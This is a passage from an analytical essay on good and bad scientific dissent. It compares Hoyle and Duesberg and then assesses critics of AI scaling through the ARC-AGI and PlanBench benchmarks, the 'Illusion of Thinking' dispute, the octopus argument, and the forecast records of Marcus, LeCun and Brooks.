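People with haemophilia provided a good test of Duesberg's theory, because contaminated blood products had infected some of them with HIV and not others. In a 1995 study of British patients with severe haemophilia, Sarah Darby and colleagues found that about 8 in 1,000 uninfected patients died each year between 1985 and 1992, while the annual death rate among infected patients had reached 81 in 1,000 by the end of that period. Duesberg kept his theory, although it could not easily explain such a difference between two groups with the same disease and similar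 treatment.

By then Duesberg had little influence on HIV research, but he gained some in politics. According to *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance*, Thabo Mbeki, soon to be president, came across a newspaper article by a magistrate with no medical training who had borrowed the rhetoric of American AIDS denialists. Mbeki and his health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and whether HIV drugs were safe, and the government delayed providing them. The commentary *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* notes that Duesberg sat on Mbeki's advisory panel.

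In 2008 Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated what the delay cost. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* describes the method. They counted the people who received antiretroviral drugs between 2000 and 2005, compared this with the number whom the country could reasonably have treated, and multiplied the shortfall by the average benefit of treatment:

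| Group | Lives affected | Years of life lost | Years per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who went without treatment | 330,000 deaths | 2.2 million | about 7 |
| Babies born with HIV because their mothers went without preventive drugs | 35,000 infections | 1.6 million | about 46 |

The result depends on an assumption about what the country could reasonably have done, which nobody can observe. The assumption is plausible, because Botswana and Namibia were less well supplied with doctors and hospitals than South Africa but reached a much larger share of their patients in those years. A separate analysis by the economist Nicoli Nattrass, which *Conspiracy beliefs and knowledge about HIV origins among adolescents in Soweto* cites, found that an earlier start would have prevented 171,000 infections. Both are estimates of the harm the government did. Duesberg's share of that harm is unknown,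 since Mbeki encountered these ideas through other people and had political reasons to find them attractive.

### Rules for telling good dissent from bad

Philosophers have tried to say what distinguishes a Hoyle from a Duesberg without simply asking who turned out to be right. Helen Longino's norms, which she set out in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), apply mainly to scientific communities:

- Venues: critics have recognised places to publish and speak.
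- Uptake: people respond to criticism, and their beliefs change over time as a result.
- Shared standards: critics appeal to at least some standards that the community accepts.
- Tempered equality of intellectual authority: arguments count for more than status or power, though expertise still matters.

Astronomers largely met these norms with Hoyle. They published his work and answered it with observations. AIDS researchers also gave Duesberg a venue, and *Science* printed an exchange between him and three of his opponents in 1988. The two dissenters differed in how they responded to criticism. Hoyle made some concessions in 1965, at least for a while, and his helium calculation went against his own theory. Duesberg replied to his critics at great length but didn't change his mind on the main point.

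But if replying is not enough, somebody has to judge whether the replies are good, which is what the two sides disagreed about in the first place. Requiring shared standards has a similar problem. Shechtman's crystals contradicted the accepted definition of a crystal, and the definition was wrong. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, conclude that neither uptake nor shared standards can identify which dissenters scientists must take seriously.

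In 2015, Biddle and Leuschner, two philosophers writing mainly about climate science, took on the narrower task of identifying dissent that holds back knowledge. They proposed four conditions that together are sufficient: wrongly rejecting the accepted hypothesis would have severe consequences; the dissenting research violates established standards; it lowers the risk of errors that would hurt producers by raising the risk of errors that would hurt the public; and those two kinds of error mostly hurt different people. One of their examples is bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that mimics the hormone oestrogen. Some industry studies tested it on a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, which made them likely to find no harm. That finding would benefit manufacturers and leave consumers with the risk.

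Hoyle passes this test easily, because nobody gets hurt if cosmologists wrongly reject the Big Bang. Biddle and Leuschner say much the same about people who reject Einstein's account of simultaneity. Such dissent may be bad science, but physicists can ignore it, whereas climate scientists have had to answer the same weak objections repeatedly, sometimes before Congress.

Duesberg is a harder case for Biddle and Leuschner. His error had severe consequences and he discounted well-controlled studies, but the risks fell largely on the same people. If HIV had been harmless, patients would have taken toxic drugs for nothing, and since it was not, patients died without the drugs. The four conditions therefore do not all hold. This does not refute the account, because Biddle and Leuschner call the conditions sufficient, not necessary, but it means the account does not cover one of the most damaging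 dissenters of the last fifty years. The account is also about damage to knowledge, while most of the damage Duesberg did was to people.

*On epistemically detrimental dissent* replaces these conditions with skewed science and effective public dissemination. This fits both men better. Hoyle was a gifted broadcaster, who coined the name "big bang" on BBC radio in 1949, but he didn't skew his evidence. Miller, another philosopher, includes the use of evidential thresholds outside the accepted range, which would also cover Duesberg after the haemophilia study. But deciding what is "skewed" or "accepted" takes the same scientific judgement that a rule was supposed to replace. Wegener, for example, promoted his theory widely, and his surveys of Greenland were badly wrong.

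De Melo-Martín and Intemann also object on practical grounds in *The Fight Against Doubt*, arguing that the usual ways of targeting bad dissent do not work and may make things worse. People with the power to label dissent "harmful" can use the label against a critic who is merely inconvenient. Leuschner, in *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?*, accepts that this fear is reasonable but defends exposing manufactured doubt. Her proposal is safer than most because a journalist can document that a company secretly paid for a study without first settling the science. However, it would not have helped with Duesberg, who seems to have believed what he said.

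The criteria are more useful for judging an argument at a particular date than for classifying dissenters. Duesberg's objections deserved an answer in 1988 and had received one by 1996. Keeping him out of journals would probably not have protected South African patients, since Mbeki found the ideas in a newspaper.

A rule requiring shared standards would be especially unfair to critics of scaling, because several of them object to the standards themselves. Some have written their own tests. A test is useful even to people who disagree with its author, as Hoyle's account of how stars make carbon was useful to believers in the Big Bang, which he rejected.

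### Chollet's puzzles

In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a test made up of tasks that the test-taker has never seen, so that practice should not help. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Here is a simplified pair, with G for green and Y for yellow:

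```
Before            After
. G G G . . G     . G G G . . G
. G . G . . G     . G Y G . . G
. G G G . . G     . G G G . . G
```

The rule is to color yellow any space enclosed by green. The line on the right encloses nothing, so it stays the same. The tasks require no language, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that people need about 30 seconds for a typical task. Chollet set up the foundation with Mike Knoop to run competitions.

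Chollet's foundation has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the grids but combines several rules, and people take about five minutes per task. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small games without instructions. A player sees a grid, has a handful of actions, and must find out what each action does and how to win.

| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Best competition entry, a search through hand-written operations | about 20% |
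| 2024 | 1 | Best competition entry, a network that trained further on each task | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | 1 | OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model | 76% to 88%, depending on computing power |
| 2025 | 2 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| Early 2026 | 2 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| December 2026 | 2 | Best competition entry | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | 3 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
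| July 2026 | 3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | 3 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with its reasoning retained |
| December 2026 | 3 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| December 2026 | 3 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with its reasoning retained |

Competition entries face harder conditions than the companies' own models because they run on limited hardware without internet access. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) still described a severe gap between the entries and those models on ARC-AGI-2, and suggested that recent gains might reflect computing power as much as insight. The gap closed within months. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87% on the public leaderboard with an open-source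 LLM on four modest graphics chips, and attributed the result to many small choices in design and training.

The foundation concludes from this history that LLMs trained only to predict text were never enough. Even in March 2026, such models did poorly on the original puzzles until further training taught them to reason. The foundation also concludes that the first two versions became easier to game than Chollet had intended. Developers can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on them. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's own numbering of colours, although neither ARC nor the numbering appeared in the prompt.

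That explanation comes with specific evidence, though it is also convenient for Chollet, since a critic can always say that a successful model must have practised. Another result supports the explanation. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 36% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, more than the winner scored a year earlier. Nobody would call so small a model generally intelligent. If practice can raise scores that much, a score on ARC-AGI-2, whether high or low, is weaker evidence about a model's general intelligence than it was meant to be.

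### What a score on ARC-AGI-3 measures

The third version has a stricter scoring rule. For each level of a game that a model completes,

S = min(1.15, h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human benchmark, roughly the median among the people who completed that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the benchmark gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. So a score below 1% doesn't mean that a model could make sense of less than 1% of the games. "Humans can solve 100%" also needs care. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level.

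In July 2026 OpenAI objected to the test conditions. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it was puzzled why a model that had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics did so badly at simple games. The cause was partly the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not why it had made those moves, and once the record passed 175,000 characters the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to a sixth of what it had been.

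The foundation had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build some for a few of the games. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% unaided and 97.1% with a harness, but in another game it scored 0% either way. The researchers had in effect solved the first game themselves. By contrast, OpenAI's changes let the model remember what it had been thinking, as any human player does, and gave it no hints about any game.

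By September the foundation was publishing both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its reasoning retained, reached 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026) credits the harness for this in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, but the harness explains only part of the result. Under the standard conditions, the best score had still risen from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

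### Kambhampati's planning test

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) objected that most claims about LLMs' ability to plan relied on everyday tasks, where a model might remember what people usually do. It used problems from an established competition for planning programs. In the best-known kind, Blocksworld, a robot hand rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time, and a program can check whether a plan works.

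They also made a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which swaps the usual words for unrelated ones, so "pick up" might become "attack". The logic is identical, so a planner should do equally well on both versions. A model that relies on text it has seen about stacking blocks should do much worse on the disguised one, and LLMs did. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best ordinary LLM tested solved about 63% of the plain problems and under 5% of the disguised ones.

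They then tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within days of its release. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, and it often produced a plan when none was possible. A conventional planning program solved every solvable problem in a fraction of a second. Still, Kambhampati's group had published a large improvement that fit poorly with its own earlier message. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that, on a harder set of problems, GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner, though disguising the words still lowered GPT-5's score.

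The ARC-AGI-3 paper calls ARC the only benchmark that precisely identified the arrival of fluid reasoning in AI, but PlanBench arguably showed it three months earlier.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Some tests are less careful. In June 2025, researchers at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models on easy puzzles and worse on moderate ones, and that the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on hard ones. Near the point where they failed, the reasoning models also began to produce less reasoning, although they had room for more. Supplying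 the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

Critics made two main objections, the first of which concerned length. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, and listing them all would exceed the models' output limits. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves, and they did so very accurately. Alex Lawsen, who wrote the comment with Anthropic's Claude, later said that he meant it partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but others had raised the same point.

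Long answers can also fail because of rare mistakes. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it completes the 255 moves for eight disks without an error 77% of the time, the 1,023 moves for ten disks 36% of the time, and the 32,767 moves for fifteen disks practically never. A small, steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse in reasoning.

The other, more embarrassing objection was that the researchers had counted the models' answers as failures on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, they cannot all get across.

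Neither objection refutes the paper. The models were already failing at eight to ten disks, where the full answer fits easily within the limits. Apple's researchers replied that random slips in choosing words were not the main cause, because DeepSeek's R1 model still collapsed at eight disks when they removed the randomness. It did slightly better with randomness, at 18.2%. They also pointed out that models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable in only 11 moves. A model would have to get about one move in four wrong to fail 95% of the time through slips alone.

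*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated two of the tests. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages. They solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once the unsolvable cases were removed, though this is easier than it sounds because a larger boat lets a simple repeating pattern work for any number of pairs. In November 2025, a team at Cognizant completed a 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. The team asked a small LLM for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers.

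Apple's researchers found a real weakness in how models carry out long procedures, but described it as something much larger. Within weeks, critics established which part of the claim was right. The paper was productive in that sense, though checking that every puzzle had a solution would have shortened the dispute.

### After a model passes the test

When a model passes a critic's test, the critic may have made a bad forecast but built a good test. Critics who said that systems built on LLMs would never solve ARC or PlanBench were wrong. The claim that predicting more text with larger networks would not be enough has much better support, because both tests stayed difficult through several generations of larger models until developers changed the training.

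Kambhampati's group, which had argued that LLMs can't plan, called o1 a new kind of model, a "Large Reasoning Model". The label described a real change, but o1 is an LLM with further training. Moving every success into a new category would keep "LLMs can't plan" true forever but make it useless for predicting what the technology will do next. Papert's question to Dreyfus, "Which Cannot Do What?", applies here too.

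A new, harder test can be an honest refinement, especially if the critic plainly admits that a model passed the old one, explains what the old one missed, and started work on the replacement before a model passed. ARC-AGI-3 does fairly well on these criteria. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it as half a year into development when the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24%. The foundation has published the high scores prominently, and Chollet said in December 2024 that the series will end, and AGI will have arrived, when nobody can find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

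This arrangement guarantees a low score at launch. The designers look for whatever current models do badly, so the score is poor evidence of those models' general ability. The ARC-AGI-3 paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target", which is fair for a research tool but means Chollet can't lose the argument until he runs out of ideas for tests. How long each version lasts is a better measure. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and a model reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of its release.

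Some skeptics dismiss evidence against their view before it arrives. In July 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, a reader of The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, wrote, "Should GPT reach 100%, it will still be irrelevant", arguing that developers would train on similar games. As written, no result could have changed that verdict. It could have been a useful prediction if the reader had added a way to check it, for example that the same model would fail at new games unlike any public one.

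The foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. The same announcement cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, which makes it harder to say that AI contributes nothing new. A machine's failure on the first three versions was informative because ordinary people could solve the tasks, but few people can invent a new idea on demand. If the foundation drops the requirement that ordinary people can do the tasks, it will be holding AI to a harder standard than the one it originally set.

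## The record of scaling's critics up to December 2026

Most criticism of scaling has appeared in essays, talks and lists of predictions, without a benchmark. Readers can still check it when a critic gives a date or claims that no larger model will ever do a particular task. Several critics have now been writing long enough to have a track record.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020) made the broadest claim in *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper on natural language understanding. They argued that a system which learns only from the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They defined meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate, and understanding as working out i from e. A language model's training text contains only the e's, so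 on this definition no amount of text gives the model a complete pair.

Their illustration is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus listens in on the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which is plausible enough. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

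LLMs are trained on far more text than the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which saw only two people's messages, and that text presumably includes the advice about bears that the octopus couldn't give. Bender and Koller replied that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and an octopus without access to meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a model that generalises can produce replies it hasn't memorised. Chomsky's argument from "Colorless green ideas" also failed to account for generalisation.

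Bender and Koller also tried their examples on OpenAI's GPT-2. For the bear example, it generated advice to punch the animal and run to the store, or to place the sticks over one's head. They then had it continue the phrase "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once began a story without giving a number. They wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

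That last remark is a checkable claim about every model trained only to predict text, and it was already false when the paper appeared. Two months earlier, in May 2020, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, then trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition in its test right after seeing some examples in the prompt. It could add three and five, though it had not fully learned to add, since it got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right.

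Another of their thought experiments proved somewhat more accurate. In it, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run, then has to give a program's output. Bender and Koller called this test "ridiculous" because the training data lacked what the model would need. In 2024, Alex Gu and colleagues gave models a similar task with short Python functions. Code Llama, which Meta had trained to predict text and code, got nearly half the outputs right.

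Bender and Koller had an answer to this kind of result. They accepted that a learner could get partial access to meaning from code on GitHub if it could interpret the unit tests, which record what a function should return for a given input. They thought a developer would have to build in that ability, but Meta did not. Their concession is also hard to limit to code, because text about people can similarly record what they wanted and what happened next.

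The argument covers fewer systems than many people who cite it assume. Bender and Koller explicitly exempted systems that train on something more than predicting text, such as answering questions about a passage. ChatGPT and its successors all have further training, so the octopus argument does not settle whether they understand anything. Much of the debate over Bender and Koller's paper, which won an award at its conference, was about definitions. Julian Michael, who later led the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, tried to sort out the competing senses of "meaning" in *To Dissect an Octopus*. If meaning is by definition a link to something outside language, no sentence that a text-trained model writes can refute Bender and Koller, and their claim can't be used to predict which sentences the model will write.

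Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the view its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", and wrote that its output was not grounded in "any model of the world". The second claim can be tested. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. A simple program could then read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of about 2%. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal in the new position. The result shows that training on form alone can produce a model of what the text describes, but Othello is a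 tiny, closed world, so it doesn't show that an LLM has a good model of, say, a kitchen.

Much of the parrots paper warns about the energy that training uses, prejudice in internet text, and readers who mistake fluent output for considered opinion. These warnings could all be sound even if "parrot" is a poor description of language models. Bender and colleagues also asked whether researchers who used large models to beat language tests had "been led down the garden path". The answer seems to be no, given what successors to those models can now do.

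### Marcus's lists of failures

Marcus instead looked for easy questions that the newest model got wrong. In January 2020 the online magazine The Gradient published his essay *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, in which he concluded that "the system has no idea what it is talking about". When he prompted GPT-2 with a story about six frogs on a log, in which two left and three joined, its output gave the total as seventeen. When the prompt said that he had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's, the output placed them at his mother's house.

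When readers gave the same examples to GPT-3, it handled them well. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reported new failures that August in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

The blogger Scott Alexander described criticism of scaling as a cycle in *My Bet* (2022). A critic shows that a model fails at something trivial and infers that the task needs real intelligence. A bigger model does the task, and the critic moves to a slightly less trivial one. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander quotes Marcus's reply that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", but that the underlying problem remained.

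Marcus could be right about that, and new failures of the same kind are some evidence that he is. But if the seventeen frogs were evidence that GPT-2 lacked a model of the world, then a correct answer from a larger model must be some evidence that the larger model has one. A steady rise in the chance of a correct answer is also roughly what supporters of scaling had forecast.

Alexander bet that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five elaborate scenes that the best generator of 2022 could not, including a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He claimed victory after three months but had to retract the claim, then won the bet in 2025. The winning model differed from its predecessors in more than size, so the result showed that the flaws could be fixed, but not that scale alone had fixed them.

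In March 2022, Marcus wrote in the magazine *Nautilus* that "we may already be running into scaling limits". He recalls being derided for the essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". LeCun replied that neither AI nor cars with AI-powered driving assistance were hitting a wall.

| Part of the claim | What Marcus wrote in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Deep learning | Deep learning kept improving |
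| Date | "Already", with a "may" | GPT-4 met OpenAI's forecast a year later |
| Reason | Scaling laws are observations and may stop holding | Sound as a caution, but it gives no date |

In a February 2025 article for Fortune, Marcus wrote that the first signs of a wall had come from industry leaks in November 2024, more than two and a half years after his essay. By then he was describing the wall as a limit on "the pure scaling of data and compute". That claim is much narrower than one about deep learning, and it has more support, since developers turned to RLVR at about that time. But RLVR is a way of training deep networks. An investor or student who gave up on deep learning in March 2022 because of the headline would have made a serious mistake.

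### Twenty-five predictions for 2025

At the start of 2025, Marcus published *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, a list with a deadline, which critics are often accused of avoiding. He had high confidence in seventeen of the predictions, medium confidence in six and low confidence in two.

| Prediction for 2025 | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | High | Right |
| No system solves more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage | High | Right |
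| "Reasoning flubs will continue to haunt generative AI" | High | Right, though a few mistakes would be enough |
| Valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall | Medium | Wrong: OpenAI's roughly tripled in the year to October 2025 |
| A large cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important part | Low | Roughly right: Anthropic reported one on about 30 organisations |
| Possibly no "GPT-5 level" leap, but models that do well where good synthetic data exists | Low | Partly right |

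Marcus did well overall, but many of his predictions were easy. Of his seventeen high-confidence entries, one only reaffirms earlier forecasts. In nine others, he predicted that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits, thin regulation in the United States, or hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Few people would have predicted otherwise. He also gave no error rate for hallucinations or reasoning, so those predictions could have come true even if models had improved tenfold.

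The two low-confidence predictions were more useful because they could easily have been wrong. In the second, Marcus guessed that models would become "quite good" at tasks for which developers could make high-quality training data, and improve only incrementally at others. This matched the main pattern of the next two years, although models improved more than incrementally at the other tasks.

In the same post, Marcus judged his seven main predictions for 2024 to be "pretty much right on the money", though that depends on how one reads phrases such as "modest" adoption. He admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round. In December 2022 he had made a specific prediction that people would start to link deaths to chatbots, and the first such report came in 2023.

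### What a repeated warning is worth

Marcus has been weakest at predicting the behaviour of investors, or at least its timing. On 13 November 2026, Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, recalled warning since August 2023 that generative AI might prove a financial dud. He had argued that companies which train similar models on similar data can't stay ahead of each other for long, so prices fall and profits don't arrive. Shares in Nvidia had now fallen 29% over six months, those in Oracle 35% and those in the data-centre company CoreWeave 54%. He conceded that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". Three days later, Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, wrote that it "pretty much looks like game over for the current AI bubble", and that Anthropic would not find it easy to sell shares that week in the middle of a crash.

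Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it. The shares rose on the first day although US stock indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Marcus was closer on the price. He had written that Anthropic, which had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, would be lucky to reach $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) puts its value at a little over $1.3 trillion. The same article reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion the previous year, which fits Marcus's argument about profits.

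Marcus also made a well-timed call in September 2025, when he described the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI as "peak bubble". By mid-November 2026, Oracle's shares had fallen by about 61%. The 2026 decline had causes besides those he had named in 2023, including the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive and the result of the US midterm elections. Even a complete collapse would be weak evidence about what larger models can do. British railways, for example, kept growing after their shares crashed in the 1840s.

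How much should a reader learn from a warning that a critic has been giving for three years? The answer depends on how often the critic would have given it anyway. Take some invented numbers. Suppose the chance that AI progress stalls in the next two years is 30%. One critic warns of a stall 95% of the time when one is coming and 90% of the time when none is. After this critic's warning, the chance of a stall is

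(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 31%.

Another critic warns less often, 60% of the time before a stall and 10% of the time otherwise. By the same calculation, the probability of a stall after this critic's warning is 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%.

| Invented critic | Warns before a stall | Warns when no stall is coming | Chance of a stall after a warning | Chance of a stall after silence |
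|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always warns | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Warns selectively | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |

The constant critic will have the more impressive list of successes, having predicted 95% of stalls compared with the other critic's 60%, so anyone who counts only the hits will trust the wrong person. The constant critic's silence would be informative, but it is rare. Hearing the warning every month adds little, because the critic is repeating one judgement.

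The calculation covers only the fact that someone has issued a warning, not the argument behind it. Marcus's argument about price wars is worth considering on its merits however often he makes it, and readers can check it against company accounts. The same calculation applies to executives who predict every year that AGI is two years away.

### LeCun on what text leaves out

LeCun's forecasts are bolder than Marcus's and have been less accurate as a result. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move too, he said, but no text explains this. He predicted that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", was "never gonna learn about this". By the end of that year, ChatGPT could answer the question.

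This is one of the clearest misses in the dispute. LeCun named the task, extended the claim to text-trained models of any size, and gave a reason that turned out to be wrong, because text contains a great deal of indirect information about tables. He had chosen the example because it was obvious, which weakens the objection that stating what happens to the object is easier than predicting exactly where it will slide, which a robot might need to know.

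In 2023 he gave a more mathematical argument. An LLM writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off track, then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

Under LeCun's formula, a 500-token answer with a 1% chance of error at each token has less than a 1% chance of being correct. He concluded that this flaw could not be fixed without a major redesign. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. If both assumptions were true, longer answers would always be less reliable. But in September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rose as it spent longer reasoning. Models that reason at length often backtrack after making a mistake. The formula still describes some tasks fairly well, such as writing out thousands of puzzle moves without checking them.

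At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", meaning LLMs, at least as the central component of an AI system. His phrasing is close to that of Vapnik's losing 1995 bet about neural networks, which LeCun signed as a witness. The forecast runs until January 2030, and as of December 2026 LLMs are still at the centre of the leading systems.

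LeCun was still critical of LLMs in April 2026, when he told an audience at Brown University that they "are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He added that almost none of the current agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf, could predict what their actions would do. If applied to all agents, that claim fits badly with GPT-6 Astra's later near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. His claim about the physical world is stronger. He was modest about his own alternative, saying that in five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

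### Brooks's yearly scorecards

Rodney Brooks has the longest written record on the physical world. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He marked most of them NET ("no earlier than" a given year) or BY ("by" a given year). In the eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he finds that his predictions "held up pretty well" and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

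Brooks's predictions about robots have held up. In 2018 he wrote that even a laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its clutter and stairs, would come no earlier than 2026. At the start of 2026 he knew of none that could deal with a cluttered home and a single step. He also predicted that robots that help old people wash and get out of bed would arrive no earlier than 2028. By the middle of 2026, he felt safe marking that prediction correct eighteen months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, because nobody had reliably demonstrated even one such task. People had called him a pessimist for predicting that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. In 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

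His method favours him in one respect. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the thing arrives early, so it counts as correct even if the thing arrives fifty years late or never. Brooks seems aware of this, since he expects to tick off his predictions about people on Mars as "having been not wrong". He also grades himself, and uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that look as if they have arrived but, in his view, have not. His main example is driverless taxis, which rely on remote staff. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for a person to confirm what to do. His objection is fair, but such a category could let him avoid marking almost any prediction wrong. To his credit, he later agreed to count taxis with remote help when he scored his forecast for fifty cities.

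His record on AI software is harder to judge. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that papers on it had already been published. He counts LLMs as a hit, because they became famous in 2023 and the transformer paper dates from 2017. Asked whether he saw them coming, he answers "No and yes", and admits he "had no idea it would be LLMs". Counting them as a hit is generous, because LLMs are a larger version of the deep learning he had expected the next big thing to replace. He also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start to run stories that the era of deep learning was over, which could come true regardless of how deep learning progressed.

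Brooks lists what he missed under a heading about rockets. He had not foreseen the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. He also thought he had been too optimistic in expecting a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context to be in use by 2025.

Brooks says his predictions succeeded because researchers come up with ideas faster than anyone can deploy machines. His record is best on robots and vehicles, where that reason applies. This makes his record a good guide to when a robot will help someone out of bed but a poor guide to what the next LLM will be able to prove.

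### The optimists' misses, and the forecasters'

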